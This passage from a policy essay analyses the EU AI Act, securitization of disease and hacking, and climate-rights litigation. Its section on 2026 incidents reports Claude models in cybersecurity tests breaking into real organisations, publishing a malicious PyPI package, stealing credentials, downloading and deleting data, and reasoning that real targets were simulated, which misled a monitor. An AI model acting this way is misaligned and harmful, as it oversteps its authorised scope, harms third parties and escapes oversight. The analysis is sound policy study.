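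The experts who led work on this part of the Code doubted that the AI Office was ready. In a statement published with it, they called for a safety unit of 100 staff and said that nobody in the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They had written the rules for 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years.

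### The 2026 incidents, assessed both ways

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and in September published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

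According to Anthropic (2026), the model in each test had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products.

In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and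 deleted records. The model identified the company as real in its reasoning but treated it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a separate incident, during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, was not caused by a configuration error, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

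Article 27 would not have required a rights impact assessment, because it applies to certain organisations that use high-risk systems, and Anthropic was testing its own models. If someone had worked through the same questions anyway, the one about who might be affected would have given false reassurance, since everyone involved thought the target was fictional. The question about human supervision would have been more useful, because the models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run with no human stepping in between actions.

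A rights-based analysis is much easier after the event than before it, when nobody could have named the people whose data Opus 4.7 would download. Those people now have an obvious complaint about privacy, and the company can show which records it lost.

The Code would have directed attention to the right general area, since it requires companies to consider a model's dangerous tendencies as well as its abilities, including disregard for legal duties and for other people's interests. Yet the incidents fit neither cyber offence nor loss of control well. The Code's description of cyber offence emphasises malicious people who use a model to attack others, and no such people were involved. Loss of control is closer, because the testers could not reliably direct the attack to the fictional target, but the models did not resist shutdown. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incidents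 were deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control. A signatory that planned only for malicious users and models that escape human control could have missed them.

Testing was also part of the hazard. Under the Code, companies should give evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, since testing a heavily restricted model could underestimate what it can do. Anthropic was running tests of this general kind. Its pre-release checks had not detected the problem, and one type of monitor it tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Better containment would have prevented the harm even if nobody had detected the problem beforehand.

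Cases like this are particularly hard for product-safety law. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. These tests were meant to be simulated and became real by mistake, so a company could argue that the exemption still applied. The AI Office could answer that Article 55 covers risks from development, and that the Code commits signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life. That answer is much weaker for one of the four models, an internal research model, if Anthropic never puts it on the EU market.

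### Whether the incidents were "serious"

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaking into a computer counts only if it has one of these results.

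The Opus 4.7 case is the most likely to qualify. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the bulk download could count as a breach of rights law if EU data protection law covered the people concerned. Deleting the records might also count as serious harm to property, depending on how important they were and whether the company could restore them. Whether the Mythos 5 case qualifies depends on what the intrusion did to the 15 systems and the security company's database. An event that matters as evidence about loss of control may therefore become reportable because it exposed someone's personal data.

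The final Code is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model, which signatories must report within five days. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for a breach of rights law. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. On a natural reading, the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks would fall under the five-day rule, if the Code applied to those tests at all.

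The deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, after its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The Code commits signatories to track incidents, which should discourage a company from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in the Italian waste case and treated finding out about a danger as part of the duty to protect life.

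A report to the AI Office need not become public. The public knows the details of these incidents because Anthropic chose to publish its findings, including a full transcript of the Mythos 5 attack. It also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access for an initial eight weeks. Neither the victims nor the public could have used the Code to demand that information.

### Can product-safety methods protect rights?

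Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act uses a suitable instrument. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, writing in the *Common Market Law Review* in 2025, see a mismatch between product-safety tools and fundamental rights. A laboratory can establish how much weight a lift can bear, but it is much harder to write a standard for how many people a fraud detection system may wrongly accuse, because the acceptable number depends on what the accusation leads to, whether people can contest it and which groups bear the errors.

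In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers accepts risk-based regulation but thinks the Act does it badly because it relies on fixed categories and little empirical evidence and doesn't weigh risks against benefits. On this view, better measurement would improve the law. Almada and Petit's argument suggests that measurement would still miss some of what matters about rights.

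For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed people who develop and use high-risk AI systems. Many paid attention to data protection and, to some extent, bias, but had little idea how to assess effects on other rights. This supports the worry about self-assessment but does not prove that the task is impossible, since companies also had to learn how to assess data protection risks.

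Catastrophic risk poses a different problem for product-safety methods. It is easier to test whether a model gives correct advice about a pathogen than whether a welfare system treats people fairly. But aircraft and medicine regulators can learn from past failures, while AI regulators have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate how often disaster follows a good test score. Product-safety methods also assume that danger begins when a product reaches customers, and the Claude incidents began before that.

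### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

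The main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay includes the Article 27 rights assessment, so a welfare office can for now adopt a high-risk system without one, while the EU can already enforce its rules on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The drafters of the Code relied on the Act's duties for AI systems to deal with discrimination, but legislators have since delayed some of those duties.

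The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The third draft of the Code had removed both kinds of image from the process leading to compulsory assessment, on the ground that other rules would handle them better, and the ban is now one such rule. It protects victims more directly than a company's risk assessment would, but it does not replace the work that critics wanted from model developers, such as removing abuse images from training data.

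## Biosecurity and cybersecurity as security issues

The AI Act's rules on catastrophic risk are too new to judge by their results, but governments have treated infectious disease and hacking as security issues for more than twenty years. That is long enough to see what gained attention and money, what officials neglected, who could check the security bodies, and whether countries cooperated more or less.

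### AIDS at the Security Council

The UN Security Council normally deals with wars, but in July 2000 it took up AIDS. *Resolution 1308* (2000) warned that the disease could endanger "stability and security" if governments failed to control its spread. The Council's requests were modest. It was worried about the health of peacekeepers, and it encouraged countries to offer their own troops education, treatment and voluntary, confidential testing.

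Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, weighed the benefits and dangers of describing HIV/AIDS as a security issue. Security language could bring awareness and money to international AIDS programmes. But it could also shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Aid would come to depend on the donor's national interest instead of altruism. Governments could give soldiers and elites priority for treatment because they keep the state secure. Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would also undermine efforts to normalise it. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve the dilemma.

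HIV programmes got the money, but it is hard to say why. The heads of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, and of the Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poorer countries, argued that HIV was an extraordinary threat to national security. Yet when President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years in 2003, he called the plan "a work of mercy".

It is also unclear how far the harms Elbe feared occurred. Rushton, who studied how UN bodies discussed HIV, doubts that the 2000 resolution is good evidence of securitization, because security never became the dominant way those bodies dealt with the disease. In Thailand and Myanmar, securitization did not take hold at all. Civil society organisations there, made up largely of people with HIV, shaped the response around rights and rejected talk of threat and defence because it could hurt their members.

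In 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to let public hospitals give pregnant women with HIV a drug that makes them less likely to infect their babies. The court relied on the constitutional right to health care. Security Council Resolution 1308 gave patients no comparable legal claim.

Some ethicists would reserve security language for emergencies. In *Infectious diseases, security and ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark note that securitizing a disease may involve suspending ordinary rights, which is a reason to limit it to pathogens that spread rapidly. That limit would exclude HIV, which spreads slowly. A similar rule for AI would let governments use emergency powers against a sudden loss of control but not a gradual one.

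### Biodefence money after 2001

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, and federal spending on biodefence rose from less than $1 billion a year to several billion. Fear of attack almost certainly caused this increase.

Securitization theory predicts that dangers with a human enemy will attract more resources than dangers without one, and spending on the national stockpile of emergency medical supplies fits that prediction. For much of the 2010s, nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget went to anthrax vaccine. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile still had not replaced most of the masks it had distributed in the 2009 flu pandemic. But the vaccine's manufacturer also lobbied hard, so fear of terrorists may not fully explain the spending.

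Some biodefence spending added to the hazard. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. Increased funding also expanded the number of laboratories holding dangerous pathogens, and in 2009 congressional auditors found that no federal agency was responsible for counting them.

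### Virus samples and vaccines

For decades, countries had sent flu samples free of charge to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization, which used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu was killing more people than anywhere else, stopped sending its samples. It had learned that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and that Indonesians might be unable to afford it.

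Both sides appealed to security. Wealthy governments said that withholding virus samples endangered everyone. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over the virus and suggested that foreign laboratories might use it to develop weapons. But the dispute was mainly about who would get the vaccine, a question that talk of "global health security" had left out.

After four years of bargaining, WHO's member states adopted a compromise framework in 2011. Companies that benefit from the network help pay for it and agree to supply part of their vaccines, or other support, in a pandemic. Governments that want other countries to report AI incidents or share test results may face the same demand for something in return.

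The International Health Regulations are the closest thing to a rights-based law for catastrophic outbreaks. They bind almost every country, and governments have amended them since a major revision took effect in June 2007. A government must tell WHO about a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and must apply the regulations with "full respect for the dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms of persons". If it goes beyond WHO's advice, its measures should be no more intrusive than reasonable alternatives, and it must explain any that seriously disrupt travel or trade.

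A treaty can combine fast warnings with written limits on what officials may do to people. However, WHO cannot punish governments that break the International Health Regulations, and during both the 2014 Ebola epidemic and COVID-19 many countries restricted travel without giving the reasons the regulations require. The regulations also require governments to share information about an outbreak but do not clearly require them to share the virus itself, so Indonesia could deny that it had broken them when it withheld virus samples.

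### Experiments that could make a virus worse

In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had funded both projects. That December its advisory board on biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the methods.

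Critics of the recommendation said that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that nobody had a system for giving them to those officials alone. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously for one team's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other's. Both papers had appeared by June.

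Outsiders could argue with the board because its advice was public. But the argument started very late, after the government had funded the work and the teams had finished it. US officials then tried to move the decision earlier, and have changed the rules several times since:

| Date | What the US government did | Who could approve risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS, after accidents at federal laboratories | Agency heads, who could grant exceptions |
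| December 2017 | Lifted the pause and introduced a special review | The funding agency, after advice from a health department panel whose members the department did not name |
| May 2024 | Announced a single policy for two kinds of dangerous research, to start on 6 May 2025 | Universities and funding agencies, with a further review for the riskiest work |
| May 2025 | Suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy | Nobody, until the new system exists |
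| July 2026 | Published the new policy | The funding agency, after advice from an independent body |

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the May 2025 executive order came the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, after universities had already prepared for it. The White House gave itself 120 days to write a replacement and missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

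The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out the new rules. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research. Federal agencies may not fund work that could have serious consequences for society and would, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project might have such a result, an independent body must review it first. A scientist who gets such a result unexpectedly must stop and report it within 24 hours. The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

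NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy's target as research that poses the greatest risk to "our nation's security". On paper, there is more scrutiny than in 2017, although critics of security frames would expect this framing to reduce it. The review body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, and it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the rules did not apply to them. However, the agencies that fund the research will set up the body and can ignore its advice, and the body's reports must leave out anything that might compromise national security.

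The effect on international cooperation is easier to see, because agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern". A harmless cancer study would lose its funding along with an experiment on flu. The director of national intelligence helps to draw up the list of these countries. This is the national framing that securitization theory warns about, since a project's location rules it out before anyone has assessed whether it is dangerous.

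The policy also has a large gap because the government enforces it mainly through federal funding. Private companies that take no federal money are outside the rules, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a country or organisation on the list. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology, but White House officials will convene a group to monitor it.

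Security concerns helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, but they also helped prevent its enforcement. The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system before the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and could expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Members are instead expected to exchange yearly declarations, but many do not submit them. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

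### How officials talk about cyber security

In their 1998 book on securitization, Buzan and colleagues decided that hacking did not need its own category because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, thought this judgement was out of date. They cited a presidential commission, a national strategy and a new NATO-backed centre as signs that governments had accepted cyber security as a security issue. They found three features that set it apart.

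**Hypersecuritization** is talk of disasters that set one another off almost instantly. In a 1996 exercise, the research institute RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks electronically while trains and planes crashed and power failed at airbases. Buzan had used the word for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped the reference to exaggeration because calling a threat exaggerated assumes that somebody knows its real size. Nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima, but cyber disasters had no precedent. Sceptics could therefore call the warnings exaggerated, but nobody could show that such a disaster was impossible.

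Everyday security practices connect these scenarios to ordinary life. Someone who has had a credit card number stolen may find it easier to believe that hackers could empty a bank. Officials ask the public to help by updating software and avoiding suspicious downloads, but in doing so they also present careless users as a danger to everyone else. FBI officials suggested licences for computer owners, like those for drivers.

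**Technification** means presenting an issue as one for technical experts, with aims that nobody could reasonably dispute. It can take an issue out of politics as effectively as an emergency can. Moving an issue from the military to technical experts therefore does not return it to public debate, which is what Wæver hoped desecuritization would do. In AI, a test threshold may look like a purely scientific result even though somebody had to decide how much danger was acceptable.

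Their main case is Estonia. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, which many members of the Russian minority took as an attack on their place in the country. Police arrested 1,300 people during the protests, and one person died. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic, disabling the sites of the president, parliament, news media and the country's two largest banks. The *New York Times* called the attack "the first real war in cyberspace".

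Estonia's claim succeeded only in part. Its NATO allies sent experts, adopted a cyber defence policy and supported a research centre in Tallinn. But they would not treat the attacks as a military assault on a member, because nobody could trace the attacks to the Russian state and they had not damaged electricity or transport. The grievances of Russian-speaking Estonians disappeared from international coverage once officials described the hacking as a kind of terrorism.

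Hansen and Nissenbaum drew most of their material from the United States, and hacking has become more destructive since they wrote. In 2015, for instance, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The full cascade of events in RAND's exercise still has not happened.

### A flaw worth keeping secret

An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in common software can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks into foreign systems and helps protect American ones.

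Officials settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House first explained the process publicly in November 2017, amid growing concern about hoarded flaws and lost hacking tools. The NSA also runs the secretariat that oversees it, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Several departments take part in the decision, including some with no interest in spying, but outsiders cannot check how they weigh the two sides. Congress later required annual reports, and the first published figure showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept.

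The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's software for more than five years before warning the company, which released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. On 12 May, someone used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea.

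The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes what the WannaCry attack did to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not the intended target. The attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 general practices. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

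The NSA was only partly to blame. Every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, despite official alerts in March and April. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Scrutiny is easier to set up than the power to correct what it finds. If the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, the trusts would have had years to install the fix, although their record suggests that some would still have been late.

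An independent security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more computers that evening by activating a "kill switch" in the program, so Britain's hospitals had relied on the curiosity of a stranger. The NSA had kept its tool secret, which protected its own access to foreign computers until it lost control of the tool.

The NSA's current work on AI creates a similar conflict. An agency that tests models for hacking ability learns which ones would be most useful for its own operations, and it may have good reasons to withhold those results from the people whose software the models can break.

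### The UN cybercrime convention

International cooperation against hacking has grown mostly through police work. The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Propp (2026) recalls in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that Russia proposed the treaty and that Russia's early drafts alarmed rights groups and technology companies. The treaty makes certain acts criminal in every member country, gives police powers to collect electronic evidence, and commits governments to help one another.

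Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), which 18 other organisations signed, objects mainly to the treaty's requirement that governments share evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years under national law, whether or not it involves hacking. Some countries impose such sentences for journalism, peaceful protest or same-sex relationships. The groups also fear that prosecutors could use the treaty against security researchers like those who stopped WannaCry. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) adds that governments could use it to harass technology company staff.

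The treaty mentions human rights. In its *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2024), the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) welcomed a draft clause under which the convention would not permit restrictions on rights beyond those that international law already allows. But the office found that the draft left most safeguards on police powers to each government's discretion, and it wanted a judge or other independent authority to approve surveillance in advance. According to Just Security, several governments tried and failed to remove the central protections at the last minute.

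Supporters of the UN cybercrime treaty think its remaining safeguards are worth having. Page, speaking to the UN on Britain's behalf in *Human rights must be protected*, agrees that the risks are real and explains that Britain and others insisted on protections for that reason. The Freedom Online Coalition says in its *Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025) that the treaty could improve the fight against cybercrime if governments apply those protections. That is a large condition, because the treaty has no procedure for suspending members that abuse it.

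Propp reports that 96 countries had signed the UN cybercrime convention by 4 December 2026, but only three of the 40 needed had ratified it. The United States had not signed, and its State Department told The Record in October 2025 that it was still reviewing the text. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Azerbaijan ratified in April 2026 and that Qatar has declared itself not bound by articles 14 to 16, which deal with child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images shared without consent. Qatar thus rejected some of the treaty's clearest protections for victims but not its surveillance powers.

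Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, although nobody has yet applied the convention itself. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe the proposals in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and it includes a general clause for other harmful acts. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof of a gap in existing law. Anjum and Abdalla agree, because the convention can already apply to crimes committed with AI.

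Civil society groups may not be able to closely watch the meetings that will supervise the treaty, because in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far outsiders could take part. The treaty commits governments to share evidence about suspects but does not oblige them to tell software makers about the flaws their spies have found. Requiring such disclosure would have done far more to prevent WannaCry than sharing evidence about suspects.

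### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Biosecurity resembles mass-casualty misuse of AI in that both involve a culprit and knowledge that can cure people or kill them. People who test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens also face a problem that arose earlier in the H5N1 dispute. Other testers need the details to check the result, but an attacker would need those details too.

Biosecurity's methods of control are harder to transfer to AI. Biologists need pathogens, equipment and usually grants, and a government can intervene by restricting any of these. The leading AI developers are private companies that don't depend on research grants, so threatening to withdraw funding would achieve little. A laboratory can destroy its samples, but a company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies. The H5N1 experiments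 concerned a few specialists, whereas ordinary people use chatbots for many purposes, including homework and medical advice, and a ban on dangerous uses of a model would have to leave these other uses alone.

AI training may be easier to inspect than biological weapons work. A biological weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary-looking laboratory, which is part of the reason inspection is so difficult. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would know which buildings to visit, although they would have much more trouble finding a copied model. The failure to agree on inspections for biological weapons is therefore weaker evidence against an AI treaty than it first appears.

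Cybersecurity is the closer match where people use AI for hacking, because the defence is still to find the flaw, tell the manufacturer and install the fix. Disclosure works less well for other misuse. If a tester finds that a model gives dangerous biological advice, the developer can add safeguards to the version it runs on its own computers, but anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without them. Manufacturers also cannot send out an update that makes people immune to a new disease.

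Neither field has a close equivalent of loss of control. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread and evolve around vaccines, but it does not make plans. WannaCry spread far beyond its makers' reach, but it followed fixed instructions, so registering one web address was enough to stop it. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026, by contrast, interpreted evidence about their surroundings and chose new steps as they went, so a defence against one attack might not have stopped the next.

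Computer scientists once included a danger closer to loss of control in their idea of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite work from the 1990s on "cyberspace safety", the danger that complex systems will cause harm because they are unpredictable, even without an attacker. Official strategies focused more on hackers and terrorists. The 2003 US strategy described a future in which computers would be as dependable as lights or running water, although specialists kept warning that such systems are inherently insecure.

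In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly 40 times as many as the WannaCry attack affected, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The crash was an accident, and securitization theory would explain security agencies' neglect of such failures by the lack of an enemy. But the agencies may have left these failures alone because engineers were already working on them, so the case supports the theory but does not prove it.

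A gradual loss of control to AI resembles the threats in either field even less. In June 2007 a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 people without their prescriptions, which shows how dependent on computers a health service can become without anyone deciding that it should. But technicians could repair the server, and doctors still knew how to prescribe. Hansen and Nissenbaum contrast the instant disasters of cyber security with environmental dangers, which usually build up until they cross a threshold and then accelerate. Slowly handing decisions to AI systems is a danger of the environmental kind.

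## Climate change in the courts and at the Security Council

Campaigners have asked judges to treat weak climate policy as a violation of rights, and governments have asked the UN Security Council to treat warming as a threat to peace. Unlike a rubbish tip or a mudslide, climate change puts nearly everyone at some risk, and nearly everyone contributes a little to it, so these cases raise the question of who can complain.

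### Emission targets in the Dutch and German courts

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued with about 900 citizens to make the Netherlands cut its emissions faster. In 2015 a district court ordered the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made it final.

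The judges based the order on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A state must protect life against a "real and immediate" risk, but much of the harm to the Netherlands lay decades ahead. The Supreme Court took "immediate" to mean that a danger directly threatens the people concerned, even if it is a long way off. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because each country is responsible for its own share.

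The 25% figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. In 2007 the IPCC reported that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to limit warming to about 2°C. The Dutch government had accepted that range in international talks and could not explain why a smaller cut would be enough. The court could therefore hold the state to an existing figure instead of devising its own, and it left the choice of measures to politicians.

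The order changed government policy. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a case record from an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, reports that the responsible minister linked limits on coal power and a tax reform to the 2018 appeal ruling. One coal plant had to close in 2019 instead of 2024. In 2020 the government doubled its green energy subsidies for the year to €4 billion, explicitly to help reach the 25% reduction target. The Netherlands met the target that year, but emissions rose after the COVID-19 lockdowns and the reduction fell back below 25%. The government had capped the output of coal plants for 2022 to 2024 but lifted the cap in June 2022 because Russia was cutting gas supplies.

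Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned differently in *Neubauer*, a case named after one of the young activists who brought it. The claimants challenged a law that limited emissions only up to 2030. The court held that the law violated fundamental rights because its provisions for the years from 2031 were insufficient (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* (Bodle and Sina, 2021) reports that the judges accepted that the state must protect people now alive from climate change, but found that the law stayed within the state's wide discretion over how to do so.

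The court found a violation in the effect on later freedom. If Germany used up most of its remaining emissions by 2030, it would have to cut so sharply afterwards that the state might restrict almost any activity, since almost all of them produce emissions. The court called fundamental rights "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" (as translated in a quotation by University College Cork). These rights protect people against a government that postpones the burden until it becomes unbearable.

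On this argument, the claimants did not have to prove that a flood or a heatwave would hit them. With AI, citizens might similarly go to court now over the freedoms they would lose later if their government let companies build dangerous systems until only mass surveillance or a forced shutdown could contain them. But the German judges could estimate how much of the country's carbon budget, the total it could still emit, would be left in 2030, whereas nobody can calculate how close a given number of unregulated models would bring a country to an emergency.

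The court gave legislators until the end of 2022 to amend the law, according to the University of Victoria's *German Klimaklage (Neubauer, et al. v. Germany)*. Parliament did so in about two months, in June 2021, raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it relaxed the rules that held each sector of the economy to annual emissions limits.

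### When everyone is at risk

Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state where rising seas were spoiling fresh water and people were fighting over the remaining land. New Zealand refused him asylum and deported him with his family in 2015. He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the deportation violated his right to life.

In *Ioane Teitiota v. New Zealand (advance unedited version)* (2020), the committee acknowledged that climate change can cause harm through slow processes as well as sudden disasters. It agreed to hear the complaint but concluded, as Climate Case Chart records, that New Zealand's decision was not clearly arbitrary or manifestly wrong. A danger common to a whole country supports an individual claim only in extreme cases, and the committee thought Kiribati still had 10 to 15 years to protect its people with other countries' help. Two members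 dissented. The ruling still established a principle for later cases that states may not deport people into climate conditions that violate the right to life, according to an announcement carried by Scoop, *Historic case opens door to climate change asylum* (2020).

The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar difficulty in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older women and an association of more than 2,000 women, with an average age of 73, argued that weak Swiss climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court rejected the four women's complaints and upheld the association's.

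The Convention does not permit an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. A claimant must normally be a victim, and the court accepts a risk of future harm as sufficient only in highly exceptional circumstances. But almost anyone could claim to be at risk from climate change. The judges worried that a generous rule would let the whole population use the courts to change national policy. A very strict rule, however, could leave people without a remedy even when their government had obviously failed, and the people warming will hurt most tend to have the least influence over present decisions.

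Under the court's test, an individual claimant must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The court called this threshold "especially high".

The four women did not meet that threshold. Belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough, and the judges found no critical medical condition that the precautions available in Switzerland could not relieve. Nobody disputed the evidence linking heatwaves to more illness and death, particularly among older women. Three of the four had described how heat affected their health. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

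An association can bring a case without being a victim itself, because it represents other people. It must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there, exist to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent people who face specific threats from climate change. It does not have to show that any of those people could have brought the case themselves. The association could therefore win even though the women who applied individually could not.

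*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* argues that the judgment makes it easier to bring climate claims through associations but effectively excludes individuals. In *Neubauer*, the German court had done nearly the reverse. It turned away two environmental associations but heard individuals, reasoning that a law can affect each person's own rights even if it affects almost everyone. The idea of a right therefore does not require courts to dismiss complaints that millions of people share. Strasbourg's rule reflects the court's view of what an international court should do.

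For a risk that everyone bears equally, such as human extinction, this choice can decide whether anyone may sue, because nobody's danger stands out enough to meet the Strasbourg test for individuals. An association could avoid this problem if the court let it represent people threatened by AI. But the judges justified the exception for associations by features of climate change, including its burden on future generations and the long-standing role of associations in environmental law. The court later refused to extend the exception to toxic waste in Italy, and an AI safety group would have to persuade it to make a second one.

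### What Switzerland had done wrong

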